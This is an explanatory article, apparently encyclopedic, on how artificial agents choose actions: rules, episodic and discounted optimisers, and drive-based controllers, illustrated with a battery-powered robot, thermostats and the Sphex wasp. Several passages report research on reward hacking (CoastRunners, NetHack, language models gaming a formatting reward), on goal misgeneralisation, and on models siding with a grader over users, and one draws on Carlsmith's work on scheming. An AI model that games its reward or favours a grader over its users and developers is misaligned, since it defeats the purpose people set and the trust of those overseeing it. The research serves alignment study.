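# Motivational structures of artificial agents: stimulus-response rules, optimisers and drives

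## What a motivational structure is

A motivational structure is the part of an artificial agent's organisation that determines which of its available actions it takes. Artificial agents are robots and programs that take in information about their surroundings and act on them, from thermostats and chess engines to language-model agents that book travel and write software. An agent's choice of action might depend on a rule an engineer wrote, a calculation about the future, or a measured quantity that has drifted from its proper level. Knowing which of these it depends on helps to predict what the agent will do in circumstances where nobody has yet observed it.

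A system's motivational structure also affects what people can fairly say it wants. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine grants that this question would be misplaced for a calculator or a compiler, because the only goal involved is the user's. Other cases are less clear. Levine compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, with a chess engine, which pursues checkmate many moves ahead, and a human being, who chooses goals and revises them over decades, and asks what increases from the first to the last. One way to approach that question is to describe what happens in each system between sensing and acting, and only then ask which goal, if any, the description supports.

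A system's actions also depend on the information it has. Levine's example is a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly labels a highway as the destination. An observer who inferred that the drone was trying to block the road would be wrong about its goal.

### The example robot

The typology has four kinds of motivational structure: stimulus-response rules, optimisers that maximise reward within one episode, optimisers that maximise discounted long-term reward, and drive-based controllers. The same small robot can run on any of them. Its battery holds 3 units of charge, and at each step it can choose WORK or CHARGE. WORK gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of charge. CHARGE gives no reward and refills the battery to 3. If the battery reaches 0, the robot stops permanently.

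The standard textbook on learning by trial and error describes a similar robot, which collects empty soda cans in an office (Sutton and Barto 2018, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). Its battery reads either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. If its battery runs out, someone has to rescue it and it loses 3 points, so the designer has built a penalty for an empty battery into the score. The robot with 3 units has no such penalty. When it stops, it loses only what it would have earned afterwards, so whether it looks after its battery depends entirely on how it chooses its actions.

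### Basic terms

A policy maps what a system has observed, together with its internal state, to what it does. Sutton and Barto write it as a probability for each action in each state. The robot's policy needs only three entries, one for each level of charge at which it can still act. The definition doesn't specify how the system arrives at an entry. An engineer can store the whole policy as a table, or a program can work out each entry when it is needed by searching through possible futures. Two robots can therefore have the same policy but quite different motivational structures.

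Reward is a number assigned to each step, and the system is built or trained to make the total over time large. The robot's reward is 1 for WORK and 0 for CHARGE. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error how to raise such a total. It rests on a proposal that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. They offer it as a useful way to formalise goals, and in one exercise they ask students to look for goal-directed tasks that the wider framework fails to capture.

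Total reward has to be measured over some period. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction after which the score is final, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. The next episode starts afresh, however the last one ended. Some tasks have no natural end. If the robot could run indefinitely, its total reward would grow without limit, and a policy that collects reward slowly and one that collects it quickly could both add up to infinity. The usual solution is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as near ones.

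The last two terms come from physiology. A set point is the value of an internal quantity, such as body temperature or battery charge, that a system acts to maintain. A drive is an internal signal that grows as the quantity moves away from its set point and pushes the system towards actions that restore it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull and gives it a mathematical form. Its drive function is lowest at the set point, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which the drive falls. A meal therefore rewards a hungry animal but penalises an overfed one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer fixes in advance which outcomes earn reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin build on *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*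 (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which treats the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. The robot's space has a single dimension, its charge.

Writers on AI risk also use "drive" in another sense. Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives" are behaviours, such as self-preservation, that would serve many goals. "Instrumental tendencies" is a less confusing name for them, since they need no set point or internal signal.

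### What separates the four types

Systems differ in whether they compare outcomes when they act. A stimulus-response rule links a condition directly to an action. The engineer who wrote the rule may well have compared outcomes beforehand, but a robot following it does not repeat the comparison. An optimiser scores each option by its results and takes the best it finds. The score may come from a prediction or from a table of values learned over many past attempts, but in both cases the optimiser compares the options at the moment of choice.

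Systems that compare outcomes differ in how much weight they give to the future. An episodic optimiser gives no weight to anything after the end of the episode. A discounted optimiser has no cut-off, but it gives less weight to later outcomes, and the discount factor γ determines how quickly that weight falls.

The remaining feature is the standard of success, which can be an external score or the system's own internal state. "Internal" is ambiguous here. Sutton and Barto class the calculation of reward as external to the agent even when it takes place inside the robot's casing, because the agent cannot alter it at will, and Yoshida and colleagues concede that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. It is safer to classify a standard by what it measures. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) lists variables such as energy, heat and strain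 on the motors, which describe the machine's condition rather than its performance at a task. These variables must also influence what the machine does, so a battery gauge that only feeds an operator's display does not qualify. By this test the robot's earnings are an external standard and its charge is an internal one. A designer can also combine the two, as Candia-Rivera does with a formula that subtracts from the task reward a weighted penalty for every internal variable outside its preferred range.

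A stimulus-response rule might make the robot CHARGE when it has 1 unit of charge and WORK when it has 2 or 3. An episodic optimiser picks the sequence of actions that earns the most before the episode ends, so it will run the battery flat on the last step if that earns one more point. A discounted optimiser weighs the 1 point it could earn now against the discounted sum of later earnings, so whether it will WORK or CHARGE on its last unit depends on how close γ is to 1. A drive-based controller with a set point of 3 units will CHARGE once the drive from its emptying battery outweighs whatever pushes it to WORK. That push has to come from a second drive or a default, because working only moves the charge further from the set point.

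| Type | Compares outcomes when it acts? | Span of time that counts | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response rule | No | None | None in use when it acts |
| Episodic optimiser | Yes | Up to the end of the episode | External score |
| Discounted optimiser | Yes | Open-ended, with less weight on later steps | External score |
| Drive-based controller | In some designs; simpler ones react to the present drive | The present gap, or longer if the system predicts | Internal state, as distance from a set point |

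The drive-based row overlaps with the optimiser row. Yoshida and colleagues describe drive-based agents that learn to act before a disturbance arrives, and these agents weigh a discounted future just as other optimisers do. Older classifications of agents place some of these boundaries differently.

A log that repeats WORK, WORK, CHARGE could come from any of the four robots: the rule, either optimiser under suitable settings, or a drive-based controller that works by default. Some of them can be told apart only when circumstances change. For example, with one step left in the episode and one unit of battery left, the episodic optimiser will WORK, while the rule will still CHARGE.

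### Designer's purpose, training score and the system's own goal

People who discuss what an AI system "wants" may mean any of three things. The designer's purpose is the result its builders hoped for, such as a tidy warehouse in the case of a warehouse robot. The training score is the number that training increased, which for the robot would be its total reward. The system's own goal is the outcome the finished system acts to bring about, though it may not have one.

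In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which was to finish the race. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that researchers trained the agent on the game's own points, assuming that points would go with finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Dharna and colleagues add that the scoring rule was only part of the cause, since the same rule would probably not have taught the agent to go in circles on a course without the lagoon.

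Designers often cannot avoid the gap between reward and purpose by rewarding the purpose directly. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the lowest level and carrying it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that a program rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers give points for intermediate achievements. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of going deeper. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where training rewards a model both for a correct answer and for putting its answer in a box. If the problems are too hard for the model, its formatting reward reaches the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero.

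Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which a deployed system pursues a goal at odds with the one its training objective encoded. In goal misgeneralisation, the score may be exactly what the designer intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a platform game in which the only reward was 10 points for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent's goal could have been "go right" or "go to the tall wall at the end", since both predict the same run. Further experiments favoured "go right". Placing the coin at random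 in just 2 percent of the training levels made the problem much smaller.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that could see its own reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. In training, an expert visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When paired with a partner that visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected heavily negative reward, although it could have avoided the penalty by standing still.

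The training score is therefore poor evidence of a system's own goal, and Levine warns against assuming that an agent trained on a reward will seek that reward. Some systems do appear to move towards seeking it, though. A language model pursuing its grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended task as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers. They then counted how often the models followed each preference. The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. In a model deliberately trained to exploit its reward, the average shift towards the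 grader was 86 percent, compared with 33 percent in the unmodified version.

The phrase "the system's own goal" is ambiguous. *Three Levels of Motivation*, a forum post, separates the goals explicitly represented inside a program from the goals the program pursues through its actions. Its example is a noughts-and-crosses player made only of if-then rules, one for each position on the board. No line of the program refers to winning, but the player never loses, and an opponent who assumes that it is trying to win will predict its moves well. Theories of goal attribution disagree about whether such a player has a goal. The same question arises for the robot that follows a rule to work when it has 2 or 3 units left and charge when it has 1. Its program refers neither to earnings nor to staying in operation, but anyone who assumes that it aims to maximise its long-run earnings without ever going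 flat will predict every step correctly. Assuming only that it aims to keep running would predict the charging but not the work, since a robot that charged at every step would keep running just as well.

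## Stimulus-response rules

Under a stimulus-response rule, a sensor registers a condition, the condition selects the rule, and the rule triggers an action. In a smoke alarm, particles enter a chamber, a signal crosses a threshold and the siren sounds. The alarm does not estimate what the siren will achieve, and it responds in the same way to smoke from a burning sofa and smoke from burnt toast.

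A stimulus-response rule can still depend on the past. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: memoryless systems, which respond only to the present input; systems that keep an internal state but process it in a fixed way; and adaptive systems, whose own activity changes how they process later inputs. A lift that remembers which buttons people have pressed has an internal state, but it still follows stimulus-response rules as long as it never compares the results of its options.

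### Tables and condition-action rules

The most literal way to store a rule of this kind is a lookup table that lists an action for each possible observation. The robot needs only three rows. But if the right action depends on what happened earlier, the table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. With n possible observations and a working life of T steps, that is n + n² + n³ + … + nᵀ rows.

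For the robot, n is 3. A table that covers 10 steps has 88,572 rows, one that covers 20 steps has more than 5 billion, and one that covers 100 steps has about 8 × 10⁴⁷. Many of these rows describe histories that the battery cannot produce, such as a rise from 1 unit to 2. Deleting them slows the growth, but the number of possible histories still rises by about 84 percent with each extra step. Richer sensors also enlarge the table, even for an agent with no memory. A camera with 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10²³⁶ different images.

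In lecture notes on artificial intelligence, Pollett (2022) describes the field's key challenge as getting rational behaviour from a "smallish program rather than a vast table". One program in the notes controls a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the current square is dirty, the cleaner sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. The program has three lines, while a table covering every sequence of up to ten observations would have about 1.4 million rows, because the cleaner can make four different observations at each step.

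These lines are condition-action rules, and they save space by ignoring most of the observation history. But once both squares are clean, the cleaner shuttles between them indefinitely, because a clean square produces the same observation whether or not the other square is still dirty.

### Braitenberg's vehicles and Brooks's robots

A condition-action rule can be just a wire from a sensor to a motor. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of two wheels. In one cart, each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side and speeds it up in response to light. A lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the cart veers right, away from the lamp. Crossing the wires makes the cart turn towards the lamp and accelerate into it. If the wires are uncrossed but light slows the motors, the cart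 turns towards the lamp and stops facing it.

Braitenberg called these behaviours fear, aggression and love. The names are partly a joke, since the reader has seen the wiring and knows that two connections produce each behaviour. Someone who saw only the carts would probably guess a much more elaborate mechanism. Braitenberg argued more generally that inventing a mechanism that behaves in an interesting way is easier than working out the mechanism from the behaviour.

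The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on a related principle in the 1980s. He stacked simple controllers in layers, all running at once. The bottom layer turned the robot away from obstacles, the layer above made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits this work with showing that competent movement does not require a central, explicit model of the world. But Ferreira argues that an agent must also set priorities and hold actions back, rather than react to every prominent signal. Brooks's robots did both to some extent, but an engineer had decided in advance which layer would take priority.

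Nils Nilsson proposed another arrangement in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), which borrows continuous feedback from control theory. The programmer lists the rules in order, and the condition of the top rule is the desired end state. The robot acts on the highest rule whose condition holds, and continues only while that rule is still the highest one that applies. If someone pushes the robot off course, a rule that fits its new position takes over, so the robot can appear to persist towards a goal although it only checks a list from the top.

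### Learned rules

Engineers don't have to write the rules themselves. An image classifier, for example, is a program that assigns labels to pictures. It takes a grid of pixel values, passes it through layers of stored numbers called weights, and calculates a score for each label, such as "cat" or "dog". It then outputs the label with the highest score.

Picking the highest score resembles what an optimiser does, but a high score for "cat" reflects how well the picture fits the label, and does not estimate what will happen if the classifier gives that answer. During training, an algorithm compared the classifier's answers with the correct labels and adjusted the weights to reduce errors. Once the weights are fixed, the classifier runs without this comparison. Its answer also normally does not affect which picture it receives next, which is part of why the philosopher Patrick Butlin denies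 that such systems are agents.

Learned rules can produce sophisticated behaviour. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained a policy network that proposed moves directly from the board position. *Agents and Devices* (2018) points out that this network plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. Like the noughts-and-crosses player made of if-then rules, the network is purely reactive but easy to predict from a goal. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well, whereas a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

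### What happens when the light is miswired

Suppose the robot has a red light that comes on when 1 unit of charge is left. Its rule is to CHARGE if the red light is on and otherwise to WORK. Starting from a full battery, it works twice, the light comes on, it charges, and the cycle repeats. The table shows its first 12 steps with working hardware and with four different faults, assuming that a failed attempt to charge uses no energy.

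| Hardware | Actions over 12 steps | Points | Final charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | WORK, WORK, CHARGE, repeated | 8 | 3 |
| Light never comes on | WORK three times, then a permanent stop | 3 | 0 |
| Light is always on | CHARGE every time | 0 | 3 |
| Light comes on at 2 units | WORK, CHARGE, repeated | 6 | 3 |
| Light works, but the charger has no power | WORK, WORK, then CHARGE ten times | 2 | 1 |

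The robot follows the same rule in every row, but an observer who did not know about the faults might describe five different characters, including a reckless robot that runs itself flat and a cautious one that recharges after every job. The cautious robot is no more concerned about its battery than the others are, and it recharges so often only because someone has connected its light to the wrong level of charge.

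The dead charger is the clearest example of how a stimulus-response rule typically fails. The light is correct and the rule triggers the action its designer intended, but the action no longer has its usual result. The robot repeats it anyway, because no part of the robot compares the charge before and after an attempt. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example in which a thermostat's thermometer sticks at 67°F. The thermostat runs the heater continuously and does not respond to the reading's failure to rise.

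An engineer could add a rule that sounds an alarm after two failed attempts to charge, but it would deal with a dead charger only because the engineer had anticipated one. The supplement compares a driver who has memorised a series of turns with one who has learned the street map. The second driver can plot routes that aren't on any memorised list.

An optimiser could make the same mistake if it relied on the same faulty light, and one with a fixed, false model of the charger might also go on charging for ever. Repeating a useless action is evidence that nothing in the system is using the result to correct the next choice. It doesn't show whether the system chose the action by rule or by calculation.

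### The Sphex wasp

The most famous illustration of this pattern is a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, someone moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never pulled it straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised this version, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

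In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who first reported it in 1879. Fabre made one wasp repeat the visit forty times, and others in her colony were just as persistent. But wasps in another colony of the same species began dragging the cricket straight in, some after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment with a related species and found that their wasp changed her behaviour after they had moved her prey four times on one day and seven times on another. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source reported it in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials.

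Later experiments also gave mixed results. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey to as many as 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the pattern and took the prey inside, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer concludes that the popular story is misleadingly one-sided, since endless repetition is not the standard result.

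Even the wasps that keep repeating the visit are weaker evidence of blind rule-following than the story suggests. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some wasps in a related genus use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, which puts them in position to grab the prey. An animal that weighed the results of its actions might make the same visits, so repetition is evidence of a fixed rule only if doing something else would clearly have served the animal better.

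Breaking the pattern is not conclusive either. *The Road to Wanting* acknowledges that a wasp who skips the check after three failures may have learned from experience or may have a further rule for skipping steps when a sequence stalls. The story illustrates how a fixed rule would fail, but the experiments do not establish that wasps follow one.

### The thermostat as a boundary case

A thermostat's rule is at least as simple as the robot's, but unlike an image classifier, a thermostat is part of a feedback loop, in which its actions affect the condition that triggered them. When it turns on the heating, the room warms up and the thermostat's next reading changes. The loop holds the temperature roughly steady, even against disturbances that the rule doesn't cover. If someone opens a window, the room cools sooner and the heating comes on more often.

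*The Road to Wanting* describes how a thermostat can confuse an outside observer. In winter, cold weather cools a house and burning gas warms it, and the thermostat keeps the two in balance. When the weather gets colder, the house burns more gas and the indoor temperature barely changes. Someone who looked only at the statistics might conclude that neither the weather nor the gas affected the indoor temperature.

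A thermostat resembles the drive-based controllers in this typology because it has a set point. But a basic model only switches the heating on or off. It has no internal signal that grows as the room gets colder, and it regulates the room's temperature rather than a quantity of its own. It is also uncertain whether thermostats belong among simple rules. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" as memoryless but "Bang Bang" thermostats as having an internal state, although engineers use both names for controllers that switch fully on or off. A gap between the two switching temperatures could matter here. If the heating comes on at 19°C and goes off at 21°C, then at 20°C it may be on or off, depending on which of those temperatures the room reached last.

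### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that people may legitimately ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. He gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He considers this reasonable because the beliefs are consistent and arise from observation, and the thermostat acts in accordance with its goal. He prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that will account for a system's behaviour, so he ascribes none to a stone. He does not use complexity as the test, because a car is more complex than a thermostat but harder to describe in terms of beliefs.

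McCarthy admits that nobody needs this language to understand a single thermostat, and that he is partly trying to provoke people who consider it sloppy. He expects it to be more useful for discussing thermostats in general, because they differ more in how they measure temperature than in the beliefs he would ascribe to them. The language can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was wrong; a valve had stuck open, so the controller could not shut off the hot water.

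This fault resembles the robot's dead charger, and McCarthy's account helps to explain it. He does not ascribe to the simple thermostat any belief about whether the heat is on, and he sees no reason to say that his heating system knew it could not stop the flow of water. He suggests that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argues that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He considers it a metaphor to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and thinks people talk this way because tools are extensions of human purposes. He adds that if a "hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs, a theory of mind could no longer explain what distinguishes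 minds from thermostats and livers.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He considered the ascription useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. A parent might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to describe empty sets and sets with one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

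The reply answers Searle's charge that beliefs would be everywhere, but it does not establish that a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that people do. McCarthy's examples support the claim that it is useful to describe a device as having beliefs, while Searle's objection is about whether the device literally has them. Even the usefulness is slight for a single thermostat, since a repairer could work just as well from the description "the sensor reads too cold".

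### Is a thermostat an agent?

More recent writers have mostly asked whether a thermostat is an agent, a question that need not involve beliefs. Ferreira says it is not, because an agent must weigh how much its situation matters, and a thermostat only switches when a reading crosses a set point. The thermostat does sense the effect of its switching, but no outcome changes how it will behave next time. Kagan and colleagues also deny that a thermostat is a true agent. They hold that a system is an agent only if its own activity can change how it processes information. AlphaGo's policy network would seem to fail that condition too once its training was over, however well it played.

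Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, reach the same conclusion with a different test. They require a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes and to adapt when that relation changes. If an electrician accidentally connects the thermostat's heating signal to the air conditioner, the thermostat will keep sending that signal even as the room gets colder.

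*Discovering Agents* (2022), whose definition Miehling and colleagues adopt, also classifies the thermostat alone as a non-agent. But it counts the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known that its signals would have different effects. Similarly, it counts the process that trains a policy as an agent, but generally not a policy that no longer changes after training.

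*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some writers class even simple feedback systems as agents. The paper leaves open what a true agent is and asks in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were one. This approach is related to Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as rational. *Agents and Devices* explains that people readily disagree about thermostats because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

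Most of this disagreement is about where to apply the word "agent". Writers who say a thermostat is not an agent do not dispute that it keeps a room at a steady temperature, and nobody in the debate claims that an ordinary thermostat revises its rule when the heating stops working.

### Function, effect and purpose

A stimulus-response rule can have a function and a reliable effect. Its function is what it is there to do, given why someone built it or why it survived. Its reliable effect is what it brings about across a range of conditions. The two can differ. A thermostat with cut wires still has the function of controlling the temperature, which is why people call it broken, but it no longer has that effect. A working thermostat reliably raises the gas bill in winter, but that is not its function.

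A system can have a function or an effect without having a purpose of its own. The purpose often belongs to whoever or whatever produced the rule. *The Road to Wanting* calls the engineer an "outside optimizer", who predicted what would happen when the heater came on at 70°F and chose the parts accordingly. The thermostat contains no such prediction. Natural selection filled the engineer's role for the wasp, but it only preserves what worked in the past and predicts nothing. For a trained classifier, the training algorithm selected the rule, and the algorithm's designers chose what counted as an error.

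The distinction matters for predicting behaviour when circumstances change. If the charger is dead, the robot will follow its rule and keep trying to CHARGE for as long as the red light stays on. An observer who mistook the designer's goal, that the robot stay charged and keep earning, for the robot's own would expect it to look for another charger, or at least to earn one more point with its last unit of charge.

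## Optimisers that care about one episode

An optimiser generates options, predicts the result of each, scores the results and takes the option with the best score it has found. When the robot has 1 unit of charge, its options are WORK and CHARGE. It predicts that WORK will earn 1 point and stop it permanently, and that CHARGE will earn nothing now but leave it with 3 units of charge. The better choice depends on how many steps remain in the episode, so the same robot with the same charge will choose differently as the end approaches.

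Any part of this process can produce a bad choice. The robot might leave a second charger across the room off its list of options, predict that a dead charger works, score the wrong thing, or stop searching too early.

### What counts as an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser by this definition because the cap's designer did the searching. Whether a system meets the definition depends on how it works inside, so good results alone don't show that it does.

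The typology is broader because it also counts programs that look up learned values instead of searching through plans. Under the stricter definition, most of the optimising in such a program happened during training. To find out whether a trained network carries out its own search, researchers have to look inside it.

### One step: choosing a news article

A contextual bandit is a program whose episodes last one step, the shortest possible length. In each episode, it receives some information about its situation, makes one choice and collects a payoff. Its designers assume that this choice does not affect the next situation it faces. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

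*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a bandit designed to choose articles for the front page of Yahoo. For each visitor, the program receives a list of numbers describing the visitor and the available articles. It estimates how likely the visitor is to click on each article, and adds a bonus that is larger for articles it has less data on. It shows the article with the highest total, records 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and updates its estimates. It gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. In a test on more than 33 million recorded events, this method got 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored information about visitors and articles.

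The bonus complicates the idea that only one step counts. Suppose the program estimates a 5 percent chance of a click for one article and 4 percent for another, but adds a bonus of 1 point to the first and 3 points to the second. It will show the second article, even though it estimates that the current visitor is less likely to click on it, and later visitors will benefit from what it learns. Li and colleagues designed the algorithm to maximise clicks over many visits, so it gives weight to future information but not to other effects on the future, such as whether today's article will change what the reader likes tomorrow. Its choice is also assumed not to affect which visitor arrives next, and Butlin counts this same feature against classing image classifiers as agents.

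### Many steps: backward induction

In chess, the value of a move depends on the moves that follow. Backward induction therefore starts at the end of the game, where the rules give each position a value, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. It then works back one move at a time. If the engine is to move, the position takes the value of the best result available to the engine. If the opponent is to move, it takes the value of the result worst for the engine, because the calculation assumes the opponent will choose that result. Repeating this step eventually gives a value to the current position and to every move from it.

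Chess has far too many positions for anyone to do this for the whole game, and programmers have done it only for endings with a few pieces left. Otherwise, engines search some way ahead and estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. In either case, nothing after the game affects the choice of move. An engine will sacrifice its queen to force checkmate, because the queen is worth nothing once the game is over.

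The robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let V(k, b) be the most the robot can still earn with k steps left and b units of charge. V is 0 when there are no steps left or no charge. Otherwise, V(k, b) is the larger of 1 + V(k − 1, b − 1), the value of WORK, and V(k − 1, 3), the value of CHARGE.

With 1 unit and one step left, WORK earns 1 point and CHARGE earns 0, so the robot works and stops. With two steps left, it can work now and stop, or charge now and work on the last step. Both earn 1 point, so it is indifferent. With three steps left, working now still earns only 1 point, but charging leaves time to work twice and earn 2, so the robot charges.

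| Steps left | With 1 unit | With 2 units | With 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WORK (1 point) | WORK (1) | WORK (1) |
| 2 | Either (1) | WORK (2) | WORK (2) |
| 3 | CHARGE (2) | Either (2) | WORK (3) |
| 4 | CHARGE (3) | Either (3) | Either (3) |

With 3 units of charge and three steps left, the optimiser works three times and drains its battery. Over 12 steps, it can follow the rule-based robot's cycle of WORK, WORK, CHARGE three times and then work for the last three steps. This earns 9 points, while the rule earns 8. The optimiser earns the extra point by using its last unit of charge, whereas the rule-based robot finishes with a full battery.

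Backward induction also takes less calculation than checking all 4,096 possible sequences of 12 actions. The robot needs only 36 comparisons, one for each combination of charge and steps left. Its policy has 36 entries instead of three, because the right action now depends on the number of steps left as well as the charge.

A learner that cannot tell how much time is left cannot follow such a policy. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a game in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for 1 point. The jump lands it in a trap, where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. If the game lasts more than one step, an agent without a clock can do no better than stay put throughout.

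The time left can also change how much risk is worth taking. Pardo and colleagues simulate a car in a slow queue. Waiting moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the time it causes a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the exit is one place away. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80 percent of the time and waiting 50 percent. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if the queue has not moved succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for overtaking at once and trying again if necessary.

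The researchers saw an equivalent of the drained battery in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When its control program was given the time remaining, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, which the researchers call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

### Where an episode ends

A time limit in training does not always limit what the trained system works towards. Pardo and colleagues also trained the hopping robot for a task with no natural end, restarting it every 200 steps to give it more varied experience. At each cut-off, their method added an estimate of the reward the robot could have received by continuing, rather than treating the cut-off as the end of all reward. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, despite training only in 200-step stretches.

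In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the stretch of activity that designers naturally treat as a unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training lasts from January to July, nothing that happens afterwards can affect it, so the incentivised episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter.

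The episode that designers define can differ from the one that training incentivises. Suppose the robot's designers call every three steps an episode but do not recharge the robot between episodes. If training counts only the points within each episode, the robot will learn to work three times in the first episode and will earn nothing in later ones. Now suppose the designers train many such robots and keep the ones with the most points after four episodes. This selection favours robots that recharge in the first episode, even though recharging lowers their score in that episode. The incentivised episode is now 12 steps long, although the designers still call three steps an episode.

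In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the longer report, Carlsmith notes that a language model's designer might treat the prediction of each word fragment as an episode. Training can still push the model to prepare for what comes next, because the standard architecture lets training shape the calculations at one position so that they also help with later predictions.

The incentivised episode also does not determine which goal a model learns. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes at a time might learn to maximise gold coins over all time, if pursuing that goal earned enough reward within the ten minutes. Carlsmith admits that the definition becomes difficult when pursuing a long-term goal earns more reward in the short term than pursuing a short-term goal would. For example, a company might reward a model immediately for actions that its managers expect to raise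 long-term profit. Training would then favour a long-term goal, even though the reward does not depend on the long-term results. A commenter on the forum version of the section called the concept confused and argued that Carlsmith had ruled out by definition something that might merely be rare.

### Myopic learners that affected later episodes

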